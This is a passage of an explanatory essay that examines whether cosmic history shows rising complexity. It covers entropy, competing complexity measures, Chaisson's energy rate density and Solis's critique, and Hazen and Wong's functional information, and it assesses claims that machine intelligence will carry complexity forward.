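# Cosmic evolution, rising complexity and the goals of machine intelligence

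## What it means for the universe to grow more complex

Cosmic evolution is the study of change in matter, life and society as one history that starts with the big bang. The early universe was nearly uniform. The oldest detectable light, the cosmic microwave background, dates from about 380,000 years after the big bang. Its temperature varies across the sky by only about 1 part in 100,000, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) guide *Planck ‘toolkit’ introduction*. In *The cosmic microwave background and inflation* (2013), ESA traces today's stars and galaxies back to those variations, which mark regions where matter was slightly denser. Gravity pulled more matter into these regions. Stars then fused light elements into heavier ones such as carbon and iron. Planets formed from gas and dust that contained those elements, and on at least one planet chemistry produced living cells. Some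 descendants of those cells evolved brains, and humans built computers.

The Harvard astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, reads this sequence as a rise in complexity, which loosely means that later systems have more parts that differ and interact. He compares it to a 14-minute film, with one minute for each billion years, in which humans appear within the last second. Chaisson uses "cosmic evolution" for the general history of galaxies, stars, planets and life everywhere. Big history is the narrower version that follows the path to humankind through our own galaxy, Sun and Earth.

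Some big historians, cosmologists and transhumanists (people who want to use technology to overcome humanity's biological limits) think that the universe moves toward complexity, that intelligence has recently carried this movement forward, and that machines will carry it next. A few conclude that people should help it along, or that a sufficiently advanced AI will want complexity of its own accord. These claims are hard to assess without knowing what complexity is and whether physics allows it to increase.

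### Entropy and local order

An old objection to the idea of rising complexity is that, according to physics, everything runs down. The objection is based on entropy, a measure of how widely energy has spread out. When heat Q flows into something at absolute temperature T, its entropy rises by Q/T, and when heat flows out, its entropy falls by the same formula. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* gives an example in which 4,000 joules of heat pass from a body at 600 kelvin to one at 250 kelvin. The hot body loses 6.67 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 16.0, so the total rises by 9.33. All 4,000 joules still exist, but they can do less work. A perfect engine that dumps its waste heat at 100 kelvin could have drawn 3,333 joules of work from them before the transfer, but only 2,400 afterwards.

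According to the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system, one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings, never falls. Physicists explain this by counting microscopic arrangements. A state's entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements that look alike from outside and k is Boltzmann's constant. Cream molecules can be arranged in vastly more ways throughout a cup of coffee than in a layer on top, so random jostling mixes the cream in and practically never separates it again.

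The second law of thermodynamics concerns total entropy, which can rise even while the entropy of one part falls. Suppose a refrigerator uses 400 joules of electrical energy to move 1,000 joules of heat from its interior at 275 kelvin (2 °C) into a kitchen at 295 kelvin (22 °C). The interior loses 1,000/275 = 3.64 joules per kelvin of entropy, while the kitchen receives all 1,400 joules and gains 4.75 joules per kelvin. Water inside the refrigerator can therefore freeze into orderly crystals while total entropy rises by 1.11 joules per kelvin. Without the electrical energy, the same transfer would add only 3.39 joules per kelvin to the kitchen, and the total would fall by 0.25, which is why no refrigerator works without power. The physicist Sean Carroll points out on his blog, Preposterous Universe, that the creationist argument from entropy against evolution would equally prove refrigerators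 impossible.

Sunlight lets living things build order, much as electricity lets a refrigerator cool its contents. Earth sends back to space about as much energy as it receives, but spread over some 22 times as many photons, according to *Understanding the Earth as a whole system* (2020). The outgoing radiation therefore carries far more entropy than the incoming sunlight, so a plant can build ordered tissue without violating the second law of thermodynamics. The flow of entropy through Earth is far larger than evolution requires. *Evolution and Earth's Entropy* (2010) compares estimates by two physicists. Daniel Styer put the flow at about 4 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin every second, and the most that evolution could have required at about 300. Ted Bunn, who analysed the second quantity more carefully, found that evolution had lowered entropy by far less than 10²¹ joules per kelvin over Earth's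 whole history. At Styer's rate, 10²¹ joules per kelvin flows through the planet in about a month.

A careful reader may notice a puzzle here. The early universe was an even gas, and an even gas sounds like the fully mixed cup, with no room left for entropy to rise. Gravity changes the picture, because matter that attracts itself has more entropy when it clumps. The magazine Astronomy (2017) describes the smooth early universe as one whose gravitational entropy lay far below what it might have been. There is still a long way to go. Egan (2010), in *Dark Energy, Anthropic Selection Effects, Entropy and Life*, estimated the present entropy of the observable universe at about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ in units of k, most of it in giant black holes, against an upper limit of the order of 10¹²³. (Whether complexity must fall as the gap closes is a separate dispute.)

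A flow of energy does not by itself make complexity rise. The Moon gets the same sunlight per square metre as Earth and also returns it to space as infrared, but nothing grows there. Chaisson accepts this, writing that thermodynamics "specifies what can happen not what necessarily will happen".

### Why complexity has no agreed measure

As cream mixes into a cup of coffee, entropy rises the whole time, but complexity, in the ordinary sense of the word, is greatest in the middle, so complexity is not simply low entropy. In *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014), Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette observe that the cup is easy to describe at the start, as a layer of cream on a layer of coffee, and at the end, as a uniform mixture. It is hard to describe halfway, when tendrils of cream run through the coffee.

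Other simple definitions of complexity run into the same problem with a crystal, a gas and a living cell. If complexity meant order, a salt crystal would be more complex than a bacterium, because a perfect crystal is as orderly as matter gets, and a few distances and symmetries describe all of it. If complexity meant the length of the shortest exact description, which mathematicians call Kolmogorov complexity, the gas would be by far the most complex of the three, because its molecules can be anywhere and the description would have to list them one at a time. A page of random letters would also be more complex than a page of Shakespeare. The cell's DNA does not repeat like a crystal, and it is not random either, since most random sequences would not keep a cell alive.

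One response is to build a formula that gives zero at both extremes. López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet (2010), in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, multiply two quantities:

C = H × D, with H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and D = Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the system is in state i, N is the number of possible states and K is a constant. H is large when the state is unpredictable, and D is large when a few states dominate. A crystal has H near zero and a gas has D near zero, so both get a C near zero, as intended. But the formula can rank the systems in between oddly. Among systems with just two states, the highest score (about 0.15, with H scaled to run from 0 to 1) goes to one that is in one state 11% of the time and in the other 89%. A biased coin fits that description, and it is not what people mean when they talk about the complexity of life. López-Ruiz and colleagues also stress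 that the answer depends on scale. A computer chip shows intricate circuits under a microscope but looks like a plain black box with a row of pins to the naked eye.

Other proposals try to measure only the interesting part of a description, and run into the problem of who decides what is interesting:

- Apparent complexity, which Aaronson and colleagues adopt for their simulated coffee cup, blurs the object first and then measures how much information the blurred version contains. The result depends on the choice of blur.
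- Effective complexity, as Gell-Mann and Lloyd define it, is the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. One must first separate the regularities from the accidents.
- Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, is roughly the time that the shortest program for an object takes to run. Aaronson and colleagues object that intricate patterns, milk tendrils among them, can come from short programs that run fast.

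Chaisson argues that biologists should stop using genome size and gene counts as markers of complexity. He points out that humans have about 3.2 billion base pairs of DNA and lungfish about 133 billion, while an apple has some 57,000 genes and a human 22,300. He prefers to measure complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second.

Wiesner and Ladyman (2019), in *Measuring complexity*, think it is a mistake to look for a single number that measures complexity. They treat complexity as a collection of features. Five are conditions: many elements, many interactions, disorder, feedback, and openness to the surroundings. Eight more are products that may arise from these conditions, such as self-organisation, nested structure, memory and adaptive behaviour. A complex system meets all the conditions and has at least one of the products. The cell qualifies, while the perfect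 crystal and the isolated gas do not. A snowflake does not qualify either, because it is static order produced by a complex system, the weather. Lists of formal measures already had more than forty entries in 2001, and Wiesner and Ladyman hold that each measure captures only some feature of complexity.

Two people can agree on every fact about stars and bacteria and still disagree about whether complexity rose between them, if they define complexity differently. Chu (2008), in *Criteria for Conceptual and Operational Notions of Complexity*, warns that the lack of a definition may be a problem for anyone who asks how complexity evolves. A claim that complexity has risen can be tested only if it specifies a measure.

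### Trend, law and purpose

The refrigerator illustrates the difference between a trend, a law and a purpose. The share of homes that have one rose through the twentieth century, which is a trend, a statement about what has happened in particular places over a particular time. Heat does not pass from a colder body to a warmer one unless something else changes as well, which is a law, a statement about what must happen whenever certain conditions hold. The refrigerator's purpose is to keep food cold, because people designed it to do so. Biologists also speak of what a heart is for, since natural selection kept the hearts that pumped well. The universe has no ancestors that selection could have acted on, so anyone who says it has a purpose needs another source for that purpose. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin found one in Christian theology. Chaisson draws cosmic history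 as an arrow from the big bang to humankind, but adds that the data show no purpose, plan or design.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that confusing trends with laws had done great damage to theories of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* outlines his argument that a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so a trend alone supports no prediction. Astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead because they combine laws with known conditions, and because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human history is not isolated and does not repeat itself. The blog Farnam Street passes on Popper's example that watching one caterpillar, however closely, will not by itself tell someone that it will become a butterfly.

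The philosopher Richard Hudelson replied that Popper never showed that laws of social development cannot exist. Believers in a cosmic law can also answer that the universe may happen only once, but it contains a great many stars, minerals and species, and a regularity could show up across those. Popper's argument does not refute them, but they still have to state the law and its conditions, because a long record of increasing complexity is not a substitute for a law.

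### Five claims

With those distinctions in hand, the larger story comes apart into five claims.

1. The trend claim is that complexity has risen over cosmic history. Chaisson makes it when he ranks galaxies, stars, planets, life and society as increasingly complex.
2. The inevitability claim is that the rise had to happen and will go on. Someone who thinks that any universe with our physics would sooner or later produce minds, and then something beyond them, holds it.
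3. The carrier claim is that machine intelligence is the next bearer of the rise. An example is the forecast that computers will take over from brains as brains once took over from genes.
4. The duty claim is that people ought to welcome or advance the rise. It is at work when someone opposes limits on AI research because they would hold back the cosmos.
5. The goal claim is that an individual advanced AI will itself aim at complexity. On this view an AI that a company built to run warehouses would, once it was clever enough, turn to filling the universe with richer structure.

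Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. For example, complexity could have increased through luck, which would make the trend claim true even if the inevitability claim were false. Chaisson himself calls the path to humankind "aimless, meandering".

Even if rising complexity is inevitable, it could continue in rainforests, in human cities or on planets around other stars while machines remained tools. Machines might even reduce complexity. If identical data centres replaced a forest, the land would hold far more computation but quite possibly less complexity, measured by the number of different parts.

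The step from the carrier claim to the duty claim goes from what will happen to what is good. A doctor can be certain that a patient will die without having any duty to hasten the death. The duty claim also fits awkwardly with a strong version of inevitability, because if complexity will keep rising whatever anyone does, nobody's help makes a difference.

People could also have the duty and still build AIs with other goals, just as parents can have a duty to raise kind children and fail at it. The goal claim doesn't depend on the other four either. If engineers built an AI to maximise some measure of complexity, the claim would be true of that AI whether or not the universe had been growing more complex.

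The goal claim is about terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, rather than instrumental goals, which it wants as a means to something else. The warehouse AI might make its surroundings more complex by installing thousands of sensors, but if it did so only to move boxes faster, complexity would not be its terminal goal. The best-known thesis about how terminal goals relate to intelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, go with almost any terminal goal (*The Superintelligent Will*, 2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. For example, he describes an AI whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and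 a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply that any given one would be easy to build.

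## Energy rate density as a measure of complexity

Chaisson finds information too hard to define and measure, so he measures complexity by energy instead. Organised things need a supply of energy to stay organised: a star that stops fusing collapses, and a person who stops eating dies. Chaisson expects that the more structure and activity a system has to keep up, the more energy must flow through it. The total flow would be a poor guide, because a galaxy handles far more energy than a cell does, so he divides by mass. The result is energy rate density, which he writes as Φm:

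Φm = energy flowing through a system each second ÷ mass of the system

Chaisson usually gives energy rate density in ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g). An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so 1 watt per kilogram equals 10,000 erg/s/g. *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (Chaisson, 2015) defines the quantity to include only energy that is available to do work.

### Working out the values

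The Sun radiates about 4 × 10³³ ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its Φm is about 2 erg/s/g. The Sun is bright because it is enormous, although a 70-kilogram piece of average Sun would give off only about 14 thousandths of a watt.

To calculate a person's energy rate density, Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, considers a 70-kilogram adult who eats 2,700 kilocalories a day. That is 11.3 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or about 131 watts. Dividing by 70 kilograms gives 1.9 watts per kilogram, or roughly 2 × 10⁴ erg/s/g. Gram for gram, a person uses nearly 10,000 times as much energy as the Sun.

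The energy rate density of world society depends on what mass is counted. Chaisson counts human bodies and leaves out buildings, roads and vehicles. In 2012 about 7 billion people used about 18 trillion watts, or about 2,600 watts each. With an average body mass of 50 kilograms, including children, that gives 5 × 10⁵ erg/s/g.

His figure for the Boeing 747 does not follow from his stated inputs. He gives 110 megawatts of engine power, a mass of 180 tons and a Φm of 2.7 × 10⁷, but dividing 110 megawatts by 180 tonnes gives a Φm of only about 6 × 10⁶. The published value is correct if each of the four engines delivers 110 megawatts and the tons are American short tons of 907 kilograms. His value for UNIVAC, a 1950s computer, also works only with short tons, so he probably calculated the 747 figure this way.

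By the same arithmetic, a rack of AI servers that draws 120 kilowatts and weighs 1,400 kilograms has a Φm of 8.6 × 10⁵, nearly six times that of a human brain and about a thirtieth of the jet's. The power and mass are round figures of the right order for the mid-2020s. The ranking hardly depends on their exact values, because a rack of that mass would have to draw less than 21 kilowatts to fall below the brain and nearly 4 megawatts to match the jet.

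| System | Energy flow | Mass | Φm (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 2 × 10³⁰ kg | 2 |
| Adult human | 131 W | 70 kg | 2 × 10⁴ |
| Human brain | 20 W | 1.35 kg | 1.5 × 10⁵ |
| Laptop (2012) | 60 W | 2.2 kg | 2.8 × 10⁵ |
| World society (2012) | 18 × 10¹² W | 7 billion people | 5 × 10⁵ |
| AI server rack (example) | 120,000 W | 1,400 kg | 8.6 × 10⁵ |
| Boeing 747 | 4 × 110 million W | 163,000 kg | 2.7 × 10⁷ |

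Chaisson accepts the order of this list. He thinks a jet may well be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal, but he does not think it is cleverer, and he says that Φm does not measure intelligence.

### The master graph

Chaisson's best-known picture, which he calls his master graph, plots Φm against the age of the universe. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, lists six representative points, each placed at the time when that kind of system first appeared:

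- the Milky Way, 12 billion years ago, at 0.5 erg/s/g
- the Sun, 5 billion years ago, at 2
- Earth's air and upper ocean, 4 billion years ago, at 75
- plants, 3 billion years ago, at 900
- animals, 500 million years ago, at 40,000
- human society, now, at 500,000

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Chaisson's line bends upward, which means that growth speeds up. Φm doubles about every 3.5 billion years between the Milky Way and the Sun, and about every 140 million years between animals and human society. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, estimates that early farmers 10,000 years ago used about 12,000 kilocalories per person per day, including food, and that the world average is now about 55,000, which is an even faster doubling of about every 4,500 years. He thinks that Φm tends to rise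 steeply and then level off for each kind of system, and he suspects that the overall curve is the sum of many such S-shaped curves.

Chaisson denies that the accelerating rise in energy rate density, which ends at human beings, is heading anywhere in particular. He writes that his arrow of time implies no direction for evolution, and that the only overall trend he affirms is the growth of disorder that the second law of thermodynamics requires. Animals that came to use more energy gained an advantage at the time, and he sees no evidence that any of these steps aimed at a goal. He admits in the 2012 paper that he cannot prove the absence of purpose, and calls his own statements on it "squishy opinions". He still expects complexity to keep growing, and finds it inevitable that something will one day replace humanity as the most complex system known.

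The graph also covers only part of the universe's history. Chaisson says that its points are systems on the path that led to humankind (any observers who traced their own ancestry would find a line that ended with themselves). Other objects do not fit the curve. His 2011 paper describes a star ten times as massive as the Sun, whose Φm rises from 600 to 4,000 as it fuses heavier and heavier elements. Such stars explode after only about 50 million years, and they made much of the iron and silicon in the Earth, so they existed before the Earth did. The universe therefore contained objects with a Φm in the thousands well before plants, with a Φm of 900, appeared. A graph of the highest Φm anywhere at each date would look very different from Chaisson's.

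The values for animals come from species alive today. Physiologists measure how much oxygen fish or reptiles consume, and Chaisson plots the result at the date when each group first appeared. This is reasonable if metabolism has changed little within a group. But it means that much of the curve orders present-day things by when their kind first appeared, rather than tracking how anything changed over time.

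### Hard cases

If Φm measures complexity, it should rank systems sensibly even when nobody chose them to illustrate a trend. Chaisson's own data include many cases that can test this.

A mouse has a Φm of about 4 × 10⁴, twice that of a human. He cites measurements on 50 vertebrate species, with averages of 9,000 for reptiles, 56,000 for mammals and 78,000 for birds. He explains the high values for birds by saying that flight is a complicated activity in three dimensions and that their lungs, muscles and wings are correspondingly intricate. He accepts the result for humans and says that our bodies are of average complexity for mammals.

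Body size is a simpler explanation. An animal's energy use rises more slowly than its mass, roughly as mass to the power ¾, so its energy use per gram falls as mass to the power −¼. An animal 10,000 times lighter than another would then use about ten times as much energy per gram, whatever its organs were like. Biologists dispute the exact exponent but agree that small mammals use more energy per gram. Chaisson writes that body mass seems to be the biggest cause of variation among mammals, and that it accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation among birds. Within these groups, then, Φm mostly reflects body mass.

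Energy rate density differs little across animals as a whole. Chaisson relies on metabolic rates that Makarieva and colleagues (2008) compiled for a great many species. Most animals fall between 3 × 10³ and 10⁵ erg/s/g, although their masses span some eleven orders of magnitude, from fairy flies to blue whales. This helps Chaisson's case by suggesting that living tissue works only within a certain band of energy flow. But it is also awkward for him, because if nearly all animals lie within a factor of about 30 of one another, and size explains much of the spread, there is little left for complexity to explain.

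The measure also distinguishes poorly between animals' brains, where it should work well. A mouse brain has a Φm of about 10⁵ and a human brain about 1.5 × 10⁵. Chaisson notes that the value stays roughly constant across mammalian brains that vary a thousandfold in size. Dividing by mass removes the most obvious difference between a mouse's brain and ours, which is that ours has far more neurons and connections.

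The same body can also move up or down the ranking within minutes. Chaisson gives about 3 × 10⁴ for a person fishing, 5 × 10⁴ for playing the violin, 8 × 10⁴ for cutting down a tree and 2 × 10⁵ for riding a bicycle. He takes these numbers to reflect the complexity of the task, since a cyclist has to balance. But by that measure, cutting down a tree is more complex than playing the violin. A black bear's value passes 10⁵ while it feeds in autumn and drops by orders of magnitude when it hibernates, though all its organs are still in place.

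The Sun's Φm will reach about 120 when it becomes a red giant, because it will shine far more brightly with nearly the same mass. Chaisson argues that it will in fact be more complex by then, with a helium core, hydrogen fusing in a shell around it, and steeper differences in temperature and density than the young Sun had. Here Φm agrees with ordinary judgment about structure. But in a final bright phase the Sun will reach about 2,000, more than twice his value for the average plant, and his ten-solar-mass star ends at 4,000, the same as his value for a typical fish. He nevertheless writes in his 2014 review that living things exceed stars and galaxies without exception.

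Computers give the clearest failure. Chaisson lists five, with these values in units of 10⁴ erg/s/g:

| Computer | Φm (10⁴ erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 6.4 |
| UNIVAC, 1950s | 9.5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, 1970s | 32 |
| Desktop, 1990 | 20 |
| Laptop, 2012 | 28 |

He says that this growth parallels Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every 18 months. At that rate, the number grows about a millionfold in thirty years. But Φm fell by an eighth between the Cray-1 and the laptop, a span of more than thirty years. He says the laptop is roughly as fast as an early supercomputer, so the Cray-1 ranks higher because it uses more power per kilogram to do similar work.

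Suppose that engineers redesign a chip so that it has the same circuits and the same mass, and does the same calculations, on half the power. Its Φm halves, though nothing about its organisation has become simpler. Waste has the opposite effect. An electric kettle that weighs a kilogram and draws 2,000 watts has a Φm of 2 × 10⁷, more than a hundred times that of the brain of whoever is waiting for the tea. (This would also make Φm an odd quantity to tell an AI to maximise.)

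### Which mass to count

Some of the rankings depend on where Chaisson sets a system's boundary. For Earth, he divides the sunlight the planet absorbs by the mass of only the air and roughly the top 30 metres of the ocean, which gives about 75. He reasonably leaves out the rock below because sunlight does not flow through it. If he used the whole planet's mass, the value would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times lower than the Sun's instead of well above it.

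Chaisson defends leaving buildings and roads out of society's mass by pointing out that nobody includes clothes when calculating a body's Φm. But most of the 2,600 watts that each person uses pass through engines, furnaces and wires rather than a human body. If society's mass, including its equipment, came to 1.3 tonnes per person, its Φm would be no higher than a single adult's. The average car in his calculations weighs 1.6 tonnes. He presents society's higher Φm as an example of the whole exceeding the sum of its parts, but that result depends on what he counts as society's mass.

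The choice of how much mass to count matters even more for computers. In his 2001 book *Cosmic Evolution*, Chaisson gives the Pentium II processor a value of about 10¹¹, some 350,000 times that of the laptop in the table. Much of this gap depends on how much of the machine is weighed, so it is a poor measure of how complex a processor is compared with a computer.

### Solis's critique

Ken Solis, a physician, gives the fullest critique in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (2023), which examines the version of the measure in *Cosmic Evolution*. Solis admires the book and thinks big historians should still read it, but does not think it establishes Φm as a measure of complexity.

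Solis first objects that Chaisson's definition of complexity is too loose. He lists seven features that complexity researchers commonly name: interacting parts, change over time, a balance between order and disorder, emergent behaviour, self-organisation, unpredictability and adaptation. He proposes that a system should have at least five of them to count as complex. Stars, living things and societies pass, but cars, aircraft and computer chips fail because they do not organise themselves and they behave predictably. In the terms of medical testing, he says, Chaisson's definition is highly sensitive, because it misses no complex system, but not specific, because it also admits many systems that are not complex. He puts its specificity at about 20 per cent, but this figure deserves little weight because it is one case out of five and Solis chose the threshold himself. The underlying objection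 is more serious for anyone who wants to extend the curve to machines, because without cars, jets and chips, the top of Chaisson's graph consists of human society alone, and society's position there depends on leaving out the mass of its machines.

Solis also objects that Chaisson never checks Φm against any other measure. He compares this to a doctor who announces that a new test catches every heart attack, when the test is the only evidence that the heart attacks happened. Chaisson concluded from a Φm of 10¹¹ that the Pentium II was more complex than a human brain. Solis thinks this result should have cast doubt on the measure, because the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and does much more than arithmetic.

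Chaisson rejects gene counts as a measure of complexity partly because they place an apple above a human. This argument relies on a prior judgment that a human is more complex than an apple. Yet when Φm places a mouse above a human, he keeps the measure and revises the judgment. He would need to explain why a surprising ranking is a reason to reject gene counts but not Φm, and the papers discussed here do not explain this.

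Solis also objects that the theory is about free energy, the part that can do work, while the values in the book are for total energy, including whatever the system wastes, as Chaisson himself says. An efficient system will therefore look simpler than a wasteful one, as with the redesigned chip. Chaisson also counts energy differently for different systems. For plants he includes only the energy that photosynthesis captures, about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the ground, but for the air and upper ocean he includes all the sunlight they absorb.

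Solis also objects that the book shifts from the complexity of systems to that of materials and activities. The book treats the energy released by burning hay, softwood, hardwood and coal as a sign of how ordered each one is. Solis replies that natural gas releases about twice as much energy as good coal, though a gas is about as disordered as matter gets. He doubts the bicycle example for a similar reason, since most of a cyclist's energy goes into moving large leg muscles and very little into balance.

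The numbers most damaging to energy rate density (Φm) as a measure of complexity are those for microbes. *Cosmic Evolution* gives the soil bacterium *Azotobacter* a value of 10⁷ and the gut bacterium *E. coli* 10⁶. Paramecia, which are single cells with a nucleus and many internal structures, get 10⁴, and the average plant gets 900. This order is the reverse of the one Chaisson's 2015 paper describes in words, which ranks cells with nuclei above bacteria and plants above single-celled organisms. Some bacteria in poor surroundings have a Φm of about 1, below the Sun's.

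### Outliers and optimum ranges

Chaisson answered some criticism of this kind before Solis wrote. He says critics are always finding a bird, a jellyfish or a gadget that is off the curve. Such exceptions are to be expected, he argues, because evolution needs variation, few members of any group fall exactly on its average, and neighbouring groups overlap. He claims a general trend across broad classes of system and warns against reading the exact values too closely.

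This answers scattered exceptions well, because errors in all directions cancel out in a large enough sample and a trend over many orders of magnitude remains visible. It works less well for errors that always go the same way. Small animals consistently score higher than large ones, and wasteful machines higher than efficient ones, so mice would still score above humans in a larger sample.

He also replies that each kind of system has its own optimum range of Φm, below which it starves and above which it breaks down. A cloud of gas needs enough energy to start fusing, but too much energy blows a star apart. Boiling an egg hardens it into a more structured state, while smashing it on the pavement destroys its structure. Natural selection, in a broad sense that he extends to stars and machines, removes systems that fall outside their range.

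The idea of an optimum range lets Chaisson explain why a bacterium need not be as energetic as a jet, and why his account doesn't imply that systems should use as much energy as possible. It also makes the theory harder to test. Physicists can calculate in advance when a star will ignite or explode, but nobody has an independent way to determine the optimum range for a society or a species. If survival is the evidence that a society was within its range, and collapse the evidence that it was outside, the theory fits any outcome. The range a system needs to survive is also not a scale of complexity. A mouse and a human can each be well within their own range without the mouse being more complex.

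### What Φm supports about the trend claim

Over cosmic history, systems that use far more energy per gram have appeared along the line that leads to us. Φm rises by a factor of about a million from the Milky Way to human society, on Chaisson's 2011 figures. Most of his errors and disputed choices are much smaller than that, but those about which mass to count are not. The evidence for the rise is strongest within human history, where it doesn't depend on any theory of complexity. People today use on average more than ten times as much energy each as hunter-gatherers did 300,000 years ago.

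This is evidence about energy use, and it supports the trend claim only to the extent that Φm tracks complexity. Φm may do so roughly between very broad classes. Sun-like stars have lower values than plants, and plants have lower values than most animals, which is how most people would have ranked them anyway. Solis himself suspects that Φm will broadly agree with the major steps that big historians recognise, once many examples have been measured at each level. But agreement with a prior ranking adds little unless the measure is reliable where the ranking is in doubt, and Φm is least reliable there. It cannot show whether mammals have grown more complex than reptiles in any sense beyond using more energy, or whether a data centre is more complex than the people who built it.

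Chaisson's graph cannot support a claim about the universe as a whole, because he chose its points from our own past. To test that claim, someone would have to sample systems without regard to what they led to, date them, and compare their Φm with a separate count of their parts and connections. Until then, the safest reading of his data is that later systems on the path to humankind have tended to use more energy per gram each second.

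## Functional information and a proposed law of increasing complexity

Chaisson measures energy, but the mineralogist Robert Hazen and the astrobiologist Michael Wong, both at the Carnegie Institution for Science in Washington, measure information. They consider all the ways of arranging an object's parts and ask how rare it is for an arrangement to do a given job at least as well as the object does. They call this rarity functional information, which is different from the amount of information the object contains.

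*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that functional information obeys a law of its own. It lists ten classical laws of physics, from Newton's laws of motion to electromagnetic induction, and notes that none of them describes the growth of complexity. In Hazen and Wong's book for general readers, *Time's Second Arrow* (2026), the first arrow is the rise of entropy and the second is the rise of functional information. In a passage that Carnegie Science quotes, they call evolution "a universal phenomenon, in play since the Big Bang". Popper's critics had not yet produced a law with stated conditions, and the 2023 proposal is the most explicit attempt to supply one.

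Wong and his colleagues argue that the second law of thermodynamics cannot explain complexity by itself. They imagine a universe that starts with very low entropy and runs down smoothly into a uniform soup without ever forming a star. Such a universe would obey the second law, so something else must explain why ours is different. But they suggest that the imaginary universe might lack gravity and electrical attraction, which existing physics already covers, so the thought experiment does not show that physics as a whole leaves complexity unexplained.

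### Bits of function

The biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) recounts his reason: Kolmogorov complexity depends only on how briefly one can describe a molecule, and ignores whether the molecule does anything. Szostak's measure starts from a job that some arrangements do better than others:

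I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

Here E is a level of performance, and F(E) is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform at level E or better. Functional information is measured in bits, and each extra bit corresponds to a fraction half as large.

RNA has four letters, so there are 4²⁵, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, possible strands 25 letters long. If the function is to stick to a certain target molecule and 1,000 strands do it well enough, F(E) is about 1 in 1.1 trillion, and I(E) is about 40 bits. A chemist who drew strands at random would have to test about a trillion of them, on average, to find one that worked.

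If the chemist demands a tighter grip on the target, fewer strands qualify and functional information rises:

| Strands that bind well enough | Fraction of all strands | Functional information |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | 0 bits |
| 1 million | 1 in 1.1 billion | 30 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 40 bits |
| 10 | 1 in 110 trillion | 47 bits |
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 quadrillion | 50 bits |

The maximum is 50 bits, two for each of the 25 letters, which is the number needed to specify one particular strand. If no strand can perform the function, F(E) is zero and functional information is undefined.

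According to Wong and colleagues, functional information can increase when the required performance rises or when the set of possible arrangements grows. A larger set does not always increase it, however. There are four times as many 26-letter strands as 25-letter strands. If still only 1,000 of the longer strands bound the target, functional information would rise by 2 bits. But if the extra letter made no difference to binding, 4,000 strands would bind, and functional information would stay at 40 bits.

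Functional information also depends on the function and the environment. In the Nautilus interview *Time Brings Order to the Universe*, Wong says that a coffee cup has far more functional information for holding coffee than for use as a paperweight, because many more arrangements of its atoms would keep papers in place. A strand of DNA has a great deal of functional information inside a cell and none on the surface of the Moon.

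Szostak showed that one can measure functional information in the laboratory, at least for small molecules. He made many short RNA strands, kept those that bound a chosen target, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. The functional information of the best binders climbed towards its theoretical maximum. In 2007 he and Hazen found a similar rise in a computer simulation of mutating programs whose function was to carry out computations. Some of the increases came in sudden jumps.

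### Three conditions and three sources of selection

According to Wong and his co-authors, stars, minerals and living things evolve in the same basic way, because each meets three conditions:

1. Many parts interact, and they could combine in an enormous number of ways.
2. Some process keeps producing different combinations.
3. Some combinations are more likely to last than others, because selection favours what they do.

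Wong illustrates the conditions with apple pie. Cooks can combine flour, sugar, cinnamon and apples in countless ways, most of them horrible. They tried many, and the recipes people liked ended up in cookbooks.

Biologists usually reserve the word "selection" for things that reproduce. The 2023 paper uses it much more broadly and gives it three sources. One is static persistence, which means that a structure lasts because nothing easily turns it into something more stable. Diamond, for example, forms deep in the Earth. Graphite is the more stable form of carbon at the surface, but diamond persists there because its atoms would need a lot of energy to rearrange.

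Dynamic persistence is the ability of some systems to last by staying active. A hurricane constantly takes in new air and loses old air, so the process lasts while the material changes. All such systems must consume energy, and some also help maintain their energy supply. A fire heats the wood next to it until that burns too, and in a star, pressure from fusion balances gravity. Living things also process information about their surroundings.

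The third source is novelty generation. Wong and colleagues hold that selection favours systems that can keep developing new functions, because a new function may provide a new source of energy or a new way to survive. Feathers may have helped animals keep warm before any of them flew. Hosts and viruses have driven each other to evolve new defences and attacks for billions of years.

Novelty generation is the least secure of the three. Feathers spread because they were useful at the time, not because they would later be useful for flight. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) defend a modest version of the theory in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, but they deny that selection for function generates the capacity to evolve. They argue that it only filters existing variety, which other processes have to supply. They add that where nothing reproduces, differences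 in persistence produce no cumulative change unless something keeps replenishing that variety. Diamonds, for example, outlast softer crystals but don't reproduce, so they can't pass on the advantage.

### Elements, minerals and life

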